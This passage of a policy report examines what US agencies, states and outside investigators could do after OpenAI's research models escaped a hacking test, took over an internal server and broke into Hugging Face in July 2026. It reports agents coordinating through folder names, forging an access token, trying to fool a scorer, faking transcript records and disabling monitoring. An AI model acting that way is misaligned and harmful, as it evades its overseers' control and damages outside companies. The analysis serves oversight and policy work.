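This does not prove that CAISI did nothing. OpenAI's agreement with CAISI is confidential, and officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI staff may have been among the officials OpenAI briefed before July 21, or the FBI may have asked them for help identifying the model. A technical report about servers and training methods could easily leave out contact with the government. OpenAI's failure to answer Casar is also weak evidence, since the company left many of his other questions unanswered.

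Someone at OpenAI probably told CAISI about the incident, because the two had been working together for nearly two years. But it seems unlikely that CAISI played a large role in the containment. OpenAI credited its outside helpers generously and had publicised its work with CAISI in 2025. Under pressure from Congress, it would have had strong reason to mention any help from the government's own experts. Most likely, CAISI heard about the incident around the time of the announcement and perhaps gave some advice.

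CAISI was poorly placed to do more. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned on the day OpenAI and Hugging Face made the link, though nothing suggests the incident was the reason. The office kept working and published its Kimi K3 assessment three days later.

CAISI's work on incident response was at an early stage. On May 14, eight weeks before the models reached Hugging Face, Peter Cihon of CAISI and M S Raunak of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory presented slides titled *AI Incident Management: Sketching the Problem Space* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The slides started from the AI Action Plan's recommendations, which were by then almost ten months old.

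## What CAISI could and could not do in those days

CAISI had no legal power over OpenAI at any point in July 2026. It could ask for anything, but OpenAI decided what to give. The lack of a duty to report probably mattered most. OpenAI knew by July 5 that its models had taken over one of its servers, but federal officials reportedly heard of its part in the Hugging Face break-in only shortly before July 21. By then it mattered less that CAISI could not order a stop, because OpenAI was already trying to stop the models.

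### Notice of the incident

CAISI could ask developers to tell it when something went wrong, and its unpublished agreements may contain a promise to do so. But no federal rule requires companies to report on their internal models or on incidents involving them, as Covino and colleagues note. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement but did not name the agencies, according to The National (2026), so it is unclear who else in the government learned of it.

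Three states have passed laws that require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
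| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General |
| In force in July 2026? | Yes, since January 1, 2026 | No, from January 1, 2027 | No, from January 1, 2027 |

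If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws give the developer only 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, five days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. So in July, only California's law could have required OpenAI to report anything.

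The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Any one of these counts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

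A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Levi and colleagues list New York's threshold as 100 people, but the final text uses 50, like the other two.

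*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied this definition to the Hugging Face break-in and concluded that it arguably did not qualify. The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, so deception was the only remaining ground on which it could qualify. A developer can therefore lose control of a model, and the model can attack another company, without either event being reportable in itself.

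Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report supplied some evidence. In late June, an agent used a forged access token to gain administrator rights on an internal server, and in July, agents passed messages to one another in folder names. The forged token looks like a deceptive technique, although it fooled software, not a person. OpenAI describes the folder names as a way to communicate and does not say that the agents chose them to avoid notice.

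The exception for evaluations probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, and OpenAI had not designed it to see whether models would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

The last condition, increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. One could argue that the incident met it because the definition names autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and these models did both. Arnold and Llerena counter that almost every improvement in a model's abilities raises the possible consequences of its actions, and that an incident with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. A reasonable lawyer could argue either side. A company's lawyers will usually prefer the reading under which it has nothing to file, and an official has to learn of the incident before disputing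 that reading.

If the break-in did qualify, the deadlines would not have helped much, because OpenAI disclosed it publicly on July 21. Counting from July 20, when OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face, California's 15-day limit would have ended on August 4, and even a 72-hour limit would have ended on July 23.

The earlier compromise of OpenAI's server is a better argument for a reporting duty. OpenAI found it on July 5. If a law had required a report within 72 hours, a government office would have had one by July 8, three days before the models got into Hugging Face. Under California's limit, the report would not have been due until July 20. Arnold and Llerena think that incidents like the July one may allow a relaxed timetable, so that engineers can concentrate on containing the damage. As a middle course, they suggest that a company send a bare notice at once and the details later. The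 July dates support the bare notice, provided that somebody who understands it reads it promptly.

The state reports also contain very little. A developer has to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also ask whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California officials may pass the report to the federal government, but they don't have to and must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. CAISI would have depended on a state official choosing to forward the report. California also exempts the reports from its public records law, so outsiders could not use that law to get a copy of anything OpenAI filed.

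These laws give CAISI one way to write the rules for a binding duty to report without gaining any power of its own. California can let developers follow a federal guidance document instead of its own reporting rules if the document's standards are at least roughly as strict. If CAISI wrote such a document and California accepted it, a developer that chose to follow it would violate state law by breaking it. New York and Illinois have similar provisions, although Illinois also requires the federal alternative to include independent audits. In July, CAISI's published work on incidents still went no further than the slides it had presented in May.

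### Records and testimony

Most of the evidence was on OpenAI's computers. When OpenAI took the compromised server offline on July 5, it preserved the server's storage, which would have been valuable to any investigator. CAISI could have asked for a copy, for the models' instructions and commands, and for interviews with the engineers, but OpenAI could have refused every request.

Arnold and Llerena list what a government would still need to know after reading OpenAI's July announcement. Some questions were urgent, such as whether any harm was continuing and when OpenAI planned to restart its tests. Others would help officials judge how worried to be: how hard it was to escape the test environment, whether the instructions had pushed the models towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen anything similar before.

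OpenAI's August report describes similar activity in May. On May 8, an agent that could not open some links it needed for a spreadsheet tried to attack the same server software. A few days later, agents began leaving notes for one another on the server. By May 26, some had used a flaw in the software to reach the internet. An agency that had subpoenaed records of this activity on July 21 could have had them weeks before OpenAI published its account on August 26. It could also have asked why word from the team that noticed the activity in May had not reached the people handling the July 5 compromise.

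CAISI had another possible source in Hugging Face, which had reconstructed the attack from its own logs and, as the victim, had more reason than OpenAI to share them. CAISI could have learned from those logs which servers the models entered and what they took, but not whether the same models were still running at OpenAI.

Other parts of the government can compel evidence. Federal prosecutors can use a grand jury subpoena or ask a judge for a search warrant, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. But a criminal investigation is a poor substitute for a technical one, because a company that fears prosecution will send every answer through its lawyers. The House cybersecurity subcommittee began by asking for a briefing, much as CAISI would have had to.

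### Access to a model OpenAI never planned to release

The public terms of CAISI's agreements deal with models being prepared for release. The research model that did most of the damage had no release date, and by July 28 OpenAI had encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access.

The agreements can be read more broadly. CAISI had tested models that were still unreleased in May, and the 2026 announcement mentions sharing information as well as testing. Nothing public would have stopped OpenAI from offering CAISI the research model. But an agreement about releases gives CAISI no obvious moment to ask for a model that will never be released. Unless the unpublished text covers internal models, CAISI probably could not even have complained that OpenAI was breaking a promise.

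Executive Order 14409 had the same weakness, because its review period counts back from a planned release. Covino and colleagues recommend clarifying that the order's voluntary framework applies as soon as a company starts using a model internally. That would formally close the gap, but a developer could still decline to take part.

That summer, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only after a delay the government had requested, DW reported. Meanwhile, OpenAI was running a more capable model internally with some of its safeguards off. It did not need to ask anyone about that model because the arrangement focused on releases. A developer's own staff are often the first to use its strongest models, so under this arrangement some of the most dangerous models are examined last, if at all.

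California was entitled to somewhat more information. Its law requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. CAISI has no right to such summaries. The law permits officials to forward incident reports to the federal government but gives no such permission for the summaries, and it limits access to people with a specific need to know. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, since the federal government would have to deal with most threats to national security.

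Locking the research model away in encrypted form was sensible because it reduced the chance of another escape and, unlike deletion, kept the model available for study. But CAISI then needed OpenAI to unlock the model and provide computers to run it. OpenAI could also have had a good reason to refuse to send a copy, because a second copy in a small government office would also need guarding. CAISI's testers could instead have worked on OpenAI's premises, if OpenAI had let them in.

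Even with a copy of the model, CAISI might not have been able to reproduce the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, the agents involved in the July attack had trained while they could exchange messages through the server and reach the internet. They also worked in groups, sharing stolen credentials and techniques. If CAISI had run one copy on a clean machine with a fresh task, it might have seen nothing alarming. It would also have needed the training history, the tools, a replica of the server and many copies running at once.

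GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was easier to get because it was already on the market, and developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. Testing Sol would have been worthwhile but would have understated the problem, since the research model was more capable and drove most of the attack.

### What NIST can do when a building falls down

NIST already has strong investigative powers, but only over building failures. The *National Construction Safety Team Act* (2002) lets NIST's director send a team after a building failure that killed many people or could easily have done so. The team should be in place within 48 hours if at all practicable. It must include at least one NIST employee, and the rest can be outside experts from companies, universities or other parts of government.

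After showing their credentials and a written notice, team members can enter the site, inspect records, test materials and take evidence away. The director can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas. If someone ignores a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt.

The teams look for the likely technical cause and recommend improvements to codes and practices, but they do not decide who was at fault. A related section of the U.S. Code, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bars anyone from using their reports in a lawsuit for damages over the same events. This gives witnesses some reassurance, but the protection covers the reports, so a company might still worry about the underlying records. The Act also states that it gives NIST no authority to require the adoption of building standards, codes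 or practices, so NIST cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations.

NIST has held these powers since 2002 without becoming a regulator, and it does not have to start every case with a demand. The contents of Lexaris' *15 CFR Part 270*, the regulations for these investigations, list voluntary submission of evidence, then requests, negotiations and finally subpoenas. An owner who wants to avoid a subpoena has a reason to settle during negotiations. CAISI can make requests and negotiate, but it cannot issue a subpoena if those fail.

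Arvind Raman was already NIST's director when he became acting head of CAISI on July 20. He could have signed a subpoena for the owner's maintenance records if an office building had collapsed, but he could only ask OpenAI for the records of a model that had just broken into another company.

If Congress had given NIST the same powers over AI incidents, a team might have reached OpenAI by July 22, two days after the company made the link. OpenAI had not yet reported that all of the model family's workloads were shut down, and it did not find the last leftover version until July 29. Inspectors with access to the records of what was running might have found that version sooner, or they might have missed it, as OpenAI's own engineers did for more than a week.

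An AI version of the building law would need a lower threshold and a duty to preserve logs from the first hour. The building law's teams respond to failures that kill many people or come close to it, and the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall short of that, for much the same reason that it falls short of the state definitions. The logs would need to be preserved because an AI company can change or restart its systems during an investigation, whereas the wreckage of a building stays in place.

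A NIST team might also have had to share the case with the FBI. Under the 2002 Act, a team's investigation normally takes priority over those of other federal agencies, but it loses that priority if the Attorney General finds that a crime may have caused the failure. The team can keep investigating but must help preserve the criminal evidence. Hugging Face had reported a break-in to law enforcement, so this situation could easily have arisen.

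A team that arrives quickly can still take years to finish. Congress applied the Act to NIST's work on the September 11 attacks, and NIST published its main report on the twin towers in 2005. In an AI incident, the early access would be more useful than the final report, because the models involved might be obsolete by the time the report appeared.

### Stopping the model and penalising the company

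CAISI could have advised OpenAI to stop its tests. After July 20, OpenAI would have needed little persuading to stop ExploitGym, though CAISI might have pushed it to shut down the whole model family faster. A power to stop the tests would have been far more useful on July 7, when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after finding the compromised server. An agency that knew about the compromise and could forbid the restart might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. CAISI did not know about the compromise and could not forbid the restart, and the power to forbid it would have achieved nothing without notice of the compromise.

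Several other authorities might have acted, though none had a tool made for the job:

- Export control officials could have sent OpenAI a letter like the one Anthropic received on June 12, but American employees could have kept running the model.
- A court could have ordered OpenAI to stop if Hugging Face or a government lawyer had asked and shown a threat of further harm.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could have issued warnings and offered help, but its emergency directives bind only civilian federal agencies.
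- The Federal Trade Commission could have investigated whether OpenAI's security was an unfair business practice, probably over months.
- The President could have tried an emergency statute, but the main one for economic emergencies requires a threat that comes substantially from abroad, and using the Defense Production Act to switch off a model would be untested.

An informal request from the White House might have worked faster than any of these, as it had with the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI wanted the administration's goodwill for its next model. But on July 7 officials apparently did not know that anything was wrong, so they would not have known what to ask for.

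CAISI could not fine OpenAI or otherwise penalise it. It could have ended its cooperation, which would have deprived OpenAI of some free testing, but CAISI would then have lost access to the company's models. The states can fine developers, but only for breaking state rules. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois the maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. A company that thought an incident would badly embarrass it might decide to stay silent and risk a fine.

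### One incident, two developers

An invented case shows how much depended on the company. Suppose at 9 a.m. on a Monday in July 2026, engineers at an AI company discover that an unreleased research model has broken into a payroll firm's computer systems. Copies of the model may still be running. The company has an agreement with CAISI, and the attack has injured nobody.

In the first scenario, the company wants to cooperate. It phones its usual contact at CAISI before lunch. By mid-afternoon, hour 6, two specialists from CAISI's San Francisco office are reading the logs with the engineers. They advise the company to stop every version of the model, including those in unrelated projects, and to save the records before anyone cleans up the servers. The company agrees. CAISI puts it in touch with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which offers to help the payroll firm.

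On day 2, the company runs the model for CAISI's testers in a sealed environment. The testers find that it can also escape another common type of sandbox. With the company's permission, CAISI calls the other four developers with agreements that afternoon.

By day 7 the payroll firm is threatening to sue, and the company's lawyers have joined the meetings. CAISI asks for a list of every saved version of the model. One version on the list is still running, and the company stops it. CAISI then asks for the internal messages about a warning that managers ignored in June. The lawyers refuse, and CAISI has no power to make the company hand them over.

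If the company refuses to cooperate, CAISI knows nothing about the incident at hour 6. The company is investigating privately, and the payroll firm has noticed strange traffic but does not know where it comes from.

On day 2 the payroll firm announces a breach and calls the FBI. Someone at CAISI suspects a frontier model was involved and contacts all five developers. Four check their systems and report nothing unusual. The fifth replies that it does not comment on security matters. The payroll firm shares its logs, and a CAISI tester thinks the commands look like those of a model that the fifth developer made and CAISI tested in the spring. This is a useful lead but not proof, and the confidentiality terms of CAISI's agreement with the developer may limit what CAISI can tell the FBI.

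By day 7 the FBI may or may not have enough evidence for a warrant. CAISI still has not seen the model and cannot tell whether it is running. It could ask the Commerce Secretary for an export letter based on its suspicion, but the letter would at best restrict who used the model. California's reporting deadline is still eight days away, and the company's lawyers have already concluded that the incident does not qualify.

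The real OpenAI was much closer to the first company than to the second. It contacted Hugging Face and went public within a day of making the link. But OpenAI also chose which outsiders would examine the evidence, and those it named were private organisations. CAISI's position would have been the same if OpenAI had told nobody.

### What CAISI can still contribute

CAISI can run tests that no single developer can, because it receives models from five competing companies, often with their safeguards reduced. After the July incident, it could have built an environment like OpenAI's, with a shared software server and no direct internet access, and checked whether other companies' models also tried to get out. OpenAI could investigate its own models, but its rivals were unlikely to lend it theirs. NIST's authority to run testbeds for studying AI failures would cover this work, although an office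 of CAISI's size could not do much of it at once.

CAISI can also advise agencies that have legal powers. An FBI agent or a state lawyer might ask an AI company for "the logs" and receive a million lines that leave out the important part. CAISI's staff would know to ask for the messages between AI agents and a list of every saved version of the model. In July, this advice might have been the most valuable help CAISI could offer, if another agency requested it.

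Warnings to other developers need no new law either. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaws in its software, and JFrog's fixes protected other users. But they did not address the broader danger that agents could use a shared server to communicate and plan an escape together. Any developer with a similar setup would have wanted to know this before its next test. CAISI could have called the other four companies in an afternoon, and a private call would not obviously have broken the White House's June instruction to stop publishing evaluations. It would have needed the details from OpenAI first, and probably OpenAI's permission to share them. OpenAI published its full account on August 26, so even a call at the end of July would have given the other companies almost four more weeks to check their systems.

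## August to December 2026: private investigators and new voluntary commitments

On July 29, three outside researchers invited by OpenAI began work at its offices to find out what its models had done to Hugging Face and why. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI models under control. According to The Decoder, METR had just urged companies to log incidents of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own findings. CAISI could have asked OpenAI for the same access as the three researchers, but there is no public sign that it did.

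### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own report, and describes the terms of the investigation. The researchers spent two days on site in July, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August for two days each time. METR took no payment, but it accepted free access to OpenAI's models for analysing the evidence, worth about $400,000, or about 4 percent of CAISI's basic annual budget.

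The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the ExploitGym test had contributed to the incident.

The researchers did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much of Hugging Face the models had compromised, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. They covered only the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the first warning signs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own network on July 19.

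OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of these terms. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond the deletions METR had noted. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so METR paraphrased some other passages.

METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and that its report might deter them from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. The researchers wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and editing, though they stood by their conclusions. CAISI would face much the same pressure in any investigation that needed a company's permission.

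### What the investigators learned

Most of the evidence came from two collections. One was a copy of the message board that the models had improvised by creating folders on a shared software server. It held more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and private reasoning of one agent (a single running copy of a model). Many transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they had AI agents search and summarise them.

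About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the attackers were copies of OpenAI's research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

In ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. This is impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. On July 8 an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. Hundreds of agents looked for a way to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might have clues to how it worked.

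OpenAI was not running that check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated, so the attack was unnecessary even for their own aims. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI had described them as looking for answers.

On July 10 an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials. Early the next morning it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its files, and by about 16:00 UTC another agent could run commands on one of the company's servers. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once. METR thinks some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so the shutdown was probably luck.

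The findings on concealment bear on whether California's reporting law applied. Agents researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts an agent successfully faked a record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. METR saw only small tests of this technique, but this is better evidence of deception than anything the public had in July. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the agents were trying to fool a nonexistent scorer rather than OpenAI's staff. The law's condition about catastrophic risk would also still be hard to meet. A 15-day deadline counted from July 20 would have passed about three weeks before METR published this evidence.

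The investigation had serious limits. METR estimated it had just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the evidence, although Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol tended to take the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious. The researchers did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

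### What a government investigator could have demanded

No federal agency has investigative powers designed for AI incidents. The closest model is the set of powers NIST's teams have after a building collapse, so the table compares METR's access with what a team with equivalent powers could have had at OpenAI.

| | METR and Redwood, by consent | A team with NIST's building powers |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | July 29, nine days after OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face | Within 48 hours if practicable |
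| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Anything relevant to the technical cause |
| Records | Datasets that OpenAI prepared, plus requests for more | Inspection on site, and subpoenas for what the company would rather keep |
| People | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | Sworn testimony, including from managers |
| The research model | No access | Legal authority to examine it, though probably on OpenAI's computers |
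| The final report | OpenAI could delete non-public information | NIST decides what to publish, subject to laws on confidential information |

The difference matters most for the decision to restart the tests on July 7. The day before, OpenAI had moved to a fresh copy of the compromised server, which erased the agents' messages from the working system. The seven questions did not cover who approved the restart, what those people knew, or whether anyone objected, though a team with subpoena power could have asked for the emails.

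But consent also brought help that would be hard to require by subpoena. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that had blocked METR's analysis and raised METR's usage limit tenfold. OpenAI had picked the first collection of only about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. OpenAI's researchers also took time during a busy month to explain the data.

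This is good evidence that a willing company can be very open. OpenAI let outsiders read over a thousand transcripts of its models' private reasoning, but did not let them investigate the company's decisions. For the security investigation, it worked with advisers including CrowdStrike, which OpenAI said helped validate its understanding of events.

### An unpublished framework

While METR was working, the administration finished the voluntary testing framework that Executive Order 14409 had called for in June. It showed the framework to companies in August but did not publish it. The framework reportedly has no process for public incident reporting.

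That could still allow companies to report privately to the government. Outsiders cannot tell whether it does, or whether the framework covers models that a company uses only internally, which the order had left out. The administration finished the framework within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, so it had an obvious reason to include those models, but it has not said publicly whether it did.

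### The accord of September 29

At a ceremony on September 29, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instead of Musk's SpaceX.

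The accord's signatories differ from the developers that test with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft was one of those five but did not sign.

In the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The reported commitments concern how a company supervises itself and do not appear to include telling the government about an incident. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

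In December, after meeting the six companies, the administration's AI task force set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards exist. The companies' boards will also conduct reviews in January, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

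An auditor who already knew a company's systems could save days after an incident. METR's researchers had to learn how OpenAI's data fitted together while investigating, and their understanding changed considerably between visits. But the companies will choose and hire the auditors, and the announced terms do not appear to entitle CAISI to the auditors' findings. Missing a deadline would annoy the White House, which may be enough to make most companies comply, but no law sets a penalty.

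### The Super Intelligence Force

The Washington Examiner reported that the task force that met the companies is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it.

A single senior official with the President's backing could reduce the confusion seen in June about which federal office to call and get agencies to work together faster. Clayton could also press a reluctant chief executive more effectively than an acting director at NIST.

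The announcement did not give the Force legal power over AI companies, because a president cannot create such power just by forming a task force. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate private firms. Departments that work with the Force keep their existing powers, so the Commerce Department could still send an export letter. It is unclear whether a company should now call the Force or CAISI first after an incident.

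### A new name and some incident guidance

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter noted in November that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

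CAISI became CAISSI, probably between the order of September 29 and mid-October. NIST does not give a date, but its news list uses the old name for its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released in June, and the new name for guidance published in mid-October.

The office's remit hardly changed. NIST's page on the office still lists six tasks, with "SI" where the 2025 version had "AI". The office still makes voluntary agreements and leads unclassified evaluations, and responding to incidents is still not one of its tasks. The 2025 announcement, as reproduced by SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a partner in helping industry write standards, while the current page mentions only "NIST staff".

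The guidance was a bigger development than the name. In May, CAISI had only slides outlining the problem of AI incidents. Five months later it published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the guidance is meant especially for work with pre-deployment models and models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had been testing both kinds of model when the attack began.

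The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the limits or security measures their operator imposed. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The definition excludes actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking.

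This is much broader than the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident. OpenAI's discovery on July 5 that its models had taken over a server would almost certainly have counted.

Several practices address things that went wrong in July. Companies should confine communication between agents to intended channels, restrict network access to an approved list where possible, and assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. Companies should also give outsiders a way to report incidents to them, and should verify and strengthen containment before resuming activity after an incident. The ninth practice is to notify the government, and the tenth is to share information publicly.

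A company can ignore all ten. California might eventually accept the October document, or a stricter successor, in place of its own reporting rules, but there was no sign of this by early December.

### California goes to court

California used its existing law instead. On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). The suit came 128 days after the models began breaking into Hugging Face and 118 days after OpenAI announced its role.

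Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which put infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. He also claims that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive. Neither of these main claims depends on whether the break-in met the definition of a critical safety incident. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

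Bonta's office began investigating after the attack and now calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Bonta described the attack as one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

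A lawsuit could uncover some of what METR had agreed to leave out. Each side can normally demand documents and sworn testimony from the other, so California may eventually learn who approved the July 7 restart and why. The judge could also restrict how OpenAI runs its internal tests, which no federal agency tried to do in July. But OpenAI can contest every step, and even an early order would have come months too late to help Hugging Face.

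The suit may also affect how much companies disclose. Bonta cited OpenAI's own statement in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Companies may be less willing to publish such findings if they can be used in a lawsuit. But a company that hid such a problem while advertising its safety would give a prosecutor a stronger deception claim if the facts came out later.

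### The July incident under December's arrangements

Suppose the same events happened again in early December 2026 at a company that had signed the accord and had an agreement with CAISI. The table keeps the original dates for comparison.

| Original date | What could go differently | What it would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| June 27: a monitor flags suspicious activity | Staff recognise a near-miss or an incident and escalate it | The company adopting the October practices |
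| July 5: models have taken over an internal server | The company tells the government | The company's consent; state law probably would not require a report |
| July 7: the tests restart | The company verifies containment first, and an auditor may object | The company's consent; auditors need not be in place until December 31 |
| July 16: Hugging Face announces a break-in | Hugging Face can send its evidence to a reporting channel at each developer | Each developer having set one up |
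| July 20: the two companies make the link | CAISI, the NSA and CISA hear the same day, and the Super Intelligence Force coordinates them | The company's consent |
| July 23–29: the company shuts down the model family | CAISI can offer advice based on published practices | The company accepting the advice |
| July 29: outside investigators arrive | An auditor already knows the systems | The auditor's contract with the company |
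| November 16: California sues | The company knows from the start that this could happen | State law, whether or not the company agrees |

Notifying CAISI could make the most difference on July 5. If the company did so that day, the government would have two days to ask questions before the tests restarted and six days before the models reached Hugging Face. CAISI might notice that the agents had been communicating through the server and advise the company to keep the tests off, but the company could still restart them.

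Better monitoring might help more than any of the new agreements. OpenAI now watches its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely (Fortune, 2026), so it might catch the behaviour within hours. However, the October disclosure about agents disabling monitoring is a reason not to rely on monitoring.

Deciding to call the government on July 5 would also be harder for a company than the practices make it look. At that point the models have damaged only the company's own server, and nobody outside knows. Calling would invite awkward questions and might create evidence for a later lawsuit. But staying quiet would look terrible if the models went on to attack somebody else.

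Public promises may carry a little more legal weight than they seem to. If a company announced that it followed the October practices and then broke them, a state could argue that the company had deceived its customers, much as Bonta argues about OpenAI's earlier promises. That argument would be much harder to make about a confidential agreement with CAISI, because customers have never seen the terms.

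The New York and Illinois reporting laws will do little to change this when they take effect in January. A server compromise like the one on July 5 would probably still fall outside their definition of a reportable incident, so the company would still decide whether to alert the federal government.

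## Proposals to add enforcement powers, July to December 2026

On July 23, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, House members introduced two bills that would let the federal government order a company to switch off a frontier model. More proposals followed in the autumn, including one from the head of an AI company. None had become law by early December, and most would give the new powers to someone other than CAISI.

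### A kill switch at Homeland Security

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the first bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It covers companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from running, or shut it down altogether. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

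The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, could order a shutdown in four steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to act in proportion to the danger, which could mean suspending one account or shutting down the whole model.
3. The company obeys, preserves the model's weights and operating records, warns users, and confirms that it has finished.
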